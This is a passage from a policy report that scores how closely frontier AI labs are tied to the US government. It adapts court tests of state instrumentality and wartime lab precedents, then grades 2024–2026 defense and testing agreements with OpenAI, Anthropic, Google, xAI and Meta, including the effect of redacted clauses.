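Nobody disputed that the insurer was an "organ" of the Korean state. The court listed five factors: whether the state created the entity for a national purpose, actively supervises it, makes it hire public employees and pays them, and gives it exclusive rights, as well as how the state's law treats it. The insurer qualified because a statute created it, a ministry appointed its directors, and the ministry oversaw much of its work. The banks did not qualify because a state has to own most of a company's shares directly, and the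 court held that shares owned by an organ of the state don't count, since the organ is not the state itself.

Courts don't require every factor. In a later case about a Korean financial regulator (reproduced on FindLaw), the same court said it had "no definitive test." It accepted evidence on four of the five factors as enough to establish immunity unless the other side rebutted that evidence.

The Eleventh Circuit's *United States v. Esquenazi* (2014) concerned two Florida executives who had bribed managers at Teleco, Haiti's telephone company. US law forbids bribing officials of a foreign government's "instrumentality" but doesn't define the word. The court defined it as an entity that the government controls and that performs a function the government treats as its own, and listed factors for assessing control and function. Teleco met the definition even though no Haitian law designated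 it a public institution. Haiti's central bank owned it, and the president appointed its board. *Crafting a Clearer Definition of "Instrumentality" After United States v. Esquenazi* (Lincoln, 2025) calls this fact-based inquiry the federal government's go-to rule.

For American companies, the closest case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995). Amtrak, the passenger railroad, had rejected a billboard because it was political. Congress had declared by statute that Amtrak was not a government agency, but the Court held that it was part of the government for free-speech purposes. The government had created Amtrak by special law to further governmental objectives and had kept permanent authority to appoint most of its directors. The Court confirmed in *Dep't of Transp. v. Ass'n of Am. Railroads* (2015) that the practical reality of federal control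 outweighs a statutory disclaimer.

| Factor | Court | Nearest of the seven tests |
|---|---|---|
| State created it for a national purpose | Second Circuit | None |
| State actively supervises it | Second Circuit | Research and release; joint command |
| State requires public employees and pays them | Second Circuit | Cleared and shared staff, in part |
| It holds exclusive rights | Second Circuit | None |
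| Its treatment under the state's own law | Second Circuit | None |
| Formal designation | Eleventh Circuit | None |
| Majority ownership | Eleventh Circuit | State shareholding |
| Power to hire and fire its leaders | Eleventh Circuit | Cleared and shared staff; state shareholding |
| State takes the profits and covers the losses | Eleventh Circuit | None; recorded as dependence |
| How long these signs of control have lasted | Eleventh Circuit | None; each grade has a date |
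| Monopoly over its function | Eleventh Circuit | None |
| State subsidizes its services | Eleventh Circuit | None; recorded as dependence |
| It serves the public at large | Eleventh Circuit | None |
| Public and government see its function as governmental | Eleventh Circuit | None |
| Special law created it for governmental objectives | U.S. Supreme Court | None |
| Permanent power to appoint most directors | U.S. Supreme Court | State shareholding; joint command |

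The exclusivity test is whether the state can stop a lab from selling to other customers. A monopoly or an exclusive right does not meet this test because it restricts the holder's competitors, as Teleco's monopoly did by keeping them out of its market.

Most of the unmatched factors concern a company's origins, legal status or public role. Private founders started the frontier labs, so a lab would fail these factors even if officials later took over every important decision. The courts' lists also have nothing comparable to custody of the weights or the right to refuse. Whoever appoints the board of a bank or a railroad can usually control it, but a government that holds a model's weights can run the model without controlling the company. A lab could therefore be fused with the state by this report's definition and still count as a private company in court.

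Courts also give more weight to corporate boundaries than a grader should. The holding company between the Korean insurer and one of the banks was a further obstacle to that bank's claim. OpenAI signed its defense agreement through a subsidiary, but the parent company would deserve the high grade if officials could use that agreement to decide what the parent trained.

### Two ways to combine the grades

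The simplest method is to add the seven grades, which gives a total from 0 to 21. The alternative is a threshold, under which an arrangement counts as fusion only if the government scores 3 on at least two of four tests: research and release, custody of the weights, joint command, and refusal. Neither rule comes from a published standard.

The threshold is closer to how courts decide. The definition in the Teleco case requires both control and a governmental function, so a great deal of one can't make up for the absence of the other. *The Public–Private Distinction* takes a similar approach, coding the text of leading cases to find which factors are necessary or sufficient for a court to treat private conduct as the state's.

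The threshold counts only those four tests because they cover decisions about the lab's work: what it makes, who holds the result, who gives the orders, and whether the lab can refuse. Shares, exclusive sales and vetted staff can help a government gain control of those decisions, but a government can have any of the three without that control. If a golden share let officials block a model's release, the lab would score 3 on research and release as well as on shareholding, so that power would still count toward the threshold.

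Requiring two decision rights keeps ordinary regulation out. Drug approval would score 3 on release, but the government doesn't hold the formula or direct the company's staff. The threshold of two is a judgment, and someone who thinks sole government custody of a lab's weights is enough could reasonably set it at one. In practice the difference may be small, since a government with the only master copy could also prevent the model's release.

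The four cases below show how the two rules work. The office-software vendor is a hypothetical, privately owned firm that sells agencies the same program it sells everyone else, to install on their own computers. In the cases from before AI, "weights" means the designs and the finished product.

| Case | Research | Weights | Exclusivity | Staff | Command | Shares | Refusal | Total | 3s among the four |
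|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-software vendor | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Lockheed Martin | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| Sandia under AT&T | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 14 | 2 |
| Hanford under DuPont | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 16 | 3 |

Lockheed Martin's total is 7 because it is the benchmark for grade 1. Hanford's grades for research, weights and exclusivity follow from the government's control of the plutonium project. It gets a 3 on command because DuPont answered to General Groves for the purpose and pace of the work. The 2 on refusal is uncertain because DuPont could have declined, but refusing in wartime might have hurt it well beyond this contract.

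Sandia is harder to grade. *Contracting in the National Interest* (Furman 1988) describes a contract that gave the Atomic Energy Commission responsibility for security, the right to demand any record, and sole power to decide whether to patent an invention. Those terms support a 3 on custody. But AT&T got the terms it wanted for running the laboratory. General James McCormack of the Commission wanted to pay AT&T a fee so that the Commission could make it "pay for blunders", but AT&T's negotiator refused the fee and got a contract that required only "good industrial practice". AT&T also supplied every president of the laboratory up to 1987. Sandia therefore scores 2 on command and staff. Its 1 on refusal could be a 2, given the antitrust suit that AT&T faced at the time.

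Both rules put these cases in a sensible order, but the total gives misleading results in other cases that are easy to imagine. A lab that scored 2 on all seven tests would total 7 × 2 = 14, the same as Sandia, although it could overrule or leave the government on every point. If another lab needed government approval for its releases and the government held the only master copy of its weights, but had no other power over it, that lab would total 3 + 3 = 6, one less than Lockheed Martin.

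Adding the grades also counts some powers more than once. A security order that moved a lab's researchers to a guarded federal site could raise the lab's grades for staff, custody and command. A point for government stock also counts as much as a point for control of the weights. That is hard to defend, since the government's 10 percent stake in Intel came without a board seat.

The threshold has weaknesses too. An arrangement with one 3 and six 2s would fall on the same side as a word processor subscription. The rule is best for deciding whether to call something fusion, but a reader needs the seven grades to see how close an arrangement is to fusion or which way it is moving.

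### What the Supreme Court made of Sandia

Sandia's place above the threshold has to be reconciled with a court decision about the same contract. In *United States v. New Mexico* (1982), the federal government argued before the U.S. Supreme Court that New Mexico could not tax most of the money that passed through Sandia and two other contractors. The contractors made their purchases only with federal funds, and the government owned whatever they bought.

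The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously ruled for New Mexico. It held that a contractor escapes state tax only if it is so closely tied to the government that the two cannot realistically be treated as separate, at least for the taxed activity. Sandia was a private corporation, government officials did not run its daily operations, and it gained expertise and patent licenses from the work. The government did not amend the contracts to call the contractors federal agents until two years into the lawsuit. The Court gave this change little weight, since officials could otherwise extend the government's immunity by changing a few words.

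The Court was deciding who had to pay a tax, and a company can keep its own accounts and motives while the state makes the main decisions about its work. The ruling is therefore compatible with calling the laboratory's work fused, but it is a reason not to say that AT&T itself had fused with the state. AT&T was a vast telephone company with a small subsidiary in New Mexico. By 1997 a Lockheed Martin company operated Sandia National Laboratories, so Lockheed Martin was running a fused laboratory while its aircraft business remained an ordinary contractor.

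The Court also mentioned an earlier case in which DuPont took a one-dollar fee for work on atomic weapons, the same fee it had accepted at Hanford. The trial court in that case said DuPont gained nothing else from the work, called it the Commission's "alter ego" and exempted it from state tax. None of the seven tests measures what a company gains from the deal. That gain isn't a decision right, but it is worth recording beside the grades because a firm with no commercial stake may be more willing to do what officials ask.

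### Grades for the partnerships

The table gives grades for the arrangements of 2024–2025, including the four prototype agreements both as signed and as they stood in late 2026. The four are grouped together at signing because they shared the most important clauses.

The shares column counts only stock that came with the arrangement. If it also counted stock held by the federal retirement plan's index fund, as Lockheed Martin's grade does, Google and Meta would each gain a point.

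| Arrangement | Research | Weights | Exclusivity | Staff | Command | Shares | Refusal | Total | Contested grade, reason and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST with OpenAI and Anthropic, August 2024 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | Research: officials test general models before release, but the labs may leave. High |
| Meta's new policy on Llama, November 2024 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Weights: agencies hold copies, but so can anyone. High |
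| Anthropic, Palantir and AWS, November 2024 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | Refusal: the companies' contract is private. Medium |
| OpenAI and Anduril, December 2024 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Research: the government is not a party, but Anduril may pass on its requirements. Medium |
| OpenAI and the national laboratories, January 2025 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | Weights: 2 if Los Alamos may retrain o3 or pass it on without consent. Low |
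| Claude Gov, June 2025 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 6 | Research: Anthropic adapted the model for agencies but kept safeguards. Medium |
| Detachment 201 and Meta, June 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | Staff: a serving executive is also an Army officer, but only part-time. Medium |
| Nearly free offers through the GSA, August 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Research: 1 where federal rules on model neutrality apply. Medium |
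| Four prototype agreements, as signed in 2025 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 6 | Research: 2 if "iterative refinement" covers general models. Medium |
| OpenAI's prototype agreement, late 2026 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 6 | Research and weights: key sections are redacted. Low. Refusal: untested. Low |
| Google's prototype agreement, late 2026 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 6 | Weights: its classified-network terms are unpublished. Low |
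| xAI's prototype agreement, late 2026 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 6 | Refusal: 2 if a refusal would endanger SpaceX's other federal work. Low |
| Anthropic's prototype agreement, late 2026 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | Refusal: the designation reaches other firms' defense work. High. Weights: 0 only if the department kept no copy. Medium |

No arrangement in the table scores 3 on any test, so none meets the threshold for fusion. The highest total is 6, one less than Lockheed Martin's.

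Only two arrangements from before 2026 have a grade of 2, and both involved little or no money. NIST's testing agreements earned it because they concern general models, which defense contracts seldom do, and Detachment 201 earned it because it gave a company's chief technology officer a military rank. The agreements with the $200 million ceilings score 1 almost everywhere because they give the government what a defense customer normally gets.

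### Movement between 2025 and late 2026

OpenAI's agreement changed a great deal after June 2025, but its grades stayed the same. The agreement expanded to classified networks, and the company agreed to send engineers to combatant commands. Both additions have precedents among older contractors, so both stay within grade 1. Sophia Goodfriend, the Cambridge researcher, might object that the scale misses how closely the labs and the department now work together. She would be right that closer cooperation doesn't change a grade until it gives officials more power over the lab. The scale would therefore be a poor measure of how much the labs contribute to war.

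Anthropic's total fell from 6 to 2 as the government lost the powers that came with being a customer. But the government also showed how much it could do to a supplier that refused, so the lower total isn't evidence that the company moved away from the state. The fall was also slow. The Intercept cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Central Command used Claude in the bombing of Iran after Hegseth's ban, including for "target identification". The government could therefore still run its copies months after the relationship ended, and Anthropic would still have scored 1 on custody that spring.

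These grades cover the agreements and what followed from them, but not powers the government gained elsewhere, such as the early-access framework and the request that OpenAI limit GPT-5.6. Counting everything known about each company in late 2026 would raise OpenAI's research grade to 2 and its total to 7. Anthropic, including Claude Gov and its promises of early access, would score 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 2 = 8. Neither company would have a 3 unless Commerce Secretary Lutnick's warning to Altman amounted to a veto over GPT-5.6, in which case OpenAI would have one.

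Anthropic came closest to the threshold while the export controls lasted, from June 12 to June 30, 2026. It scored 3 on release and 3 on staff, for a total of 3 + 1 + 1 + 3 + 1 + 0 + 2 = 11. Of those two grades, only release counts toward the threshold. If staff were a fifth deciding test, Anthropic would have counted as fused with the state for 18 days.

There is a case for including it, because courts treat the power to hire and fire a company's leaders as a sign of control. A government that chooses who runs a lab may not need to give it orders. But the June letter shut out foreign employees as a side effect of restricting two models, and it did not let officials choose Anthropic's leaders or its research staff as a whole. It also lasted less than three weeks, while the power that the U.S. Supreme Court found over Amtrak's board was permanent. If officials gained a lasting right to approve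 a lab's chief executive, they could probably use it to direct the lab's work, and the command grade should rise to 3.

The June controls do not justify a 3 on refusal, even though Anthropic faced prosecution if it ignored them. The refusal test concerns work that the government wants a lab to do. An order to stop selling a model already counts under release, and counting it under refusal as well would make almost any enforceable ban qualify as fusion.

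### How much the redactions matter

The late-2026 grades could be low only because the government blacked out the clauses that would raise them. We can test this by giving each hidden or unclear term in OpenAI's agreement its least intrusive reading, then its most intrusive plausible one.

| Hidden or unclear term | Least intrusive reading | Most intrusive plausible reading | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
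| "System Oversight" section | OpenAI monitors how the military uses its models | Officials help set safeguards that OpenAI also uses in its general models | Research, 1 or 2 |
| Deliverables added later | Special versions, testing and training | The right to retrain OpenAI's general model or pass it to another contractor | Weights, 1 or 2 |
| Who can work on the project | Only the embedded engineers need clearances | Vetting spreads to the researchers who use their feedback | Staff, 1 or 2 |
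| Who directs the embedded engineers | OpenAI assigns their work | Officers assign their daily tasks, and a joint body sets wider priorities | Command, 1 or 2 |
| What happens if OpenAI leaves | It loses the contract | It also loses intellectual property that it needs for other customers | Refusal, 1 or 2 |

Exclusivity stays at 1 and shareholding at 0 in both readings. The total is 6 if every term is read mildly and 2 + 2 + 1 + 2 + 2 + 0 + 2 = 11 if every term is read harshly. Because this range runs from just below Lockheed Martin's 7 to well above it, we can conclude little from the totals. The threshold gives the same result in both cases because no score reaches 3, even in the harsh readings.

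The disputed phrase about "minimal refusal rates" changes neither total, because it scores 1 on research whether or not OpenAI signed it.

The result depends on the word "plausible". A redacted clause could in principle give the department a veto over OpenAI's general models and control of its master weights. But officials asked OpenAI four months after the February amendment to hold back GPT-5.6, and Lutnick warned Altman about releasing it without approval. They would have had less need to ask or warn if a contract already gave them a veto. This isn't conclusive, since the Pentagon might hold a right that the Commerce Department couldn't use. OpenAI also says publicly that it keeps full discretion over its safeguards and can terminate the agreement if the government breaks the terms. A company preparing to sell shares would take a serious legal risk by saying this if a secret clause contradicted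 it.

The check is weaker for Google and xAI because the government has not released any part of their agreements for classified networks. The same harsh readings are possible, and neither company has described its terms in as much detail as OpenAI has. The Intercept was still waiting for the agreements in September 2026. Releasing them could change the grades more than anything in the OpenAI file.

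The redactions would also matter more if the government gained a permanent veto over releases by some other route. Every frontier lab would then score 3 on one test, and a single redacted clause on custody or command would be enough to put a lab over the threshold. A contract that is harmless today might therefore need a new grade after Congress passes a licensing law, even if its text stays the same.

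### Common mistakes

**Counting clearances.** If a security clearance counted as fusion, thousands of machine shops and universities would qualify. Once a lab has a cleared team, clearing a hundred more engineers keeps its staff grade at 1, as long as vetting is limited to classified work.

**A large contract doesn't raise a grade by itself.** Lockheed Martin's annual sales to the US government, about $52 billion, are roughly 260 times the ceiling of OpenAI's prototype agreement, and Lockheed is still an ordinary contractor. In *Rendell-Baker v. Kohn*, a case about employees dismissed by a private school that depended on public funds, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a contractor's acts don't become the government's because of its "significant or even total engagement in performing public contracts". At Hanford, where the government had the most control, DuPont's fee was a dollar. A large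 contract is still a reason to look for dependence, which may later give the government leverage.

A reader who grades only contracts will miss pressure that leaves no document, such as an official's phone call to a chief executive. The Cairo Review observes that officials now seem to expect early access, which resembles an informal review before release, whether or not anyone formally requires it.

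Such pressure can still leave traces. A lab may drop a plan soon after meeting officials, even though doing so hurts the lab and it can give no commercial reason. Its competitors may do the same in the same month. A company may describe a decision as voluntary while an official claims credit for it. Former employees and investors sometimes describe what happened, and lawsuits can produce emails, as Anthropic's did.

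None of these traces proves a threat. OpenAI may have delayed GPT-5.6 because it shared the officials' concerns. Treating all cooperation as coerced would overstate fusion, and reading only the contracts would understate it just as badly. When the evidence is a pattern of behavior, a range such as "2, possibly 3" reflects the uncertainty better than a single grade.

A grader who looks only at the lab and the government can miss pressure that passes through a third company. The Cairo Review suggests that cloud providers may become "quasi-regulators" of frontier AI, since a few of them run the machines on which labs train and serve their models. The June controls, for example, followed a report from Amazon, one of Anthropic's main suppliers. If officials could get a cloud company to cut off a lab simply by asking, they could stop a release without sending the lab a letter. The release grade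 should reflect that power, even though the lab's agreements with the government would not show it.
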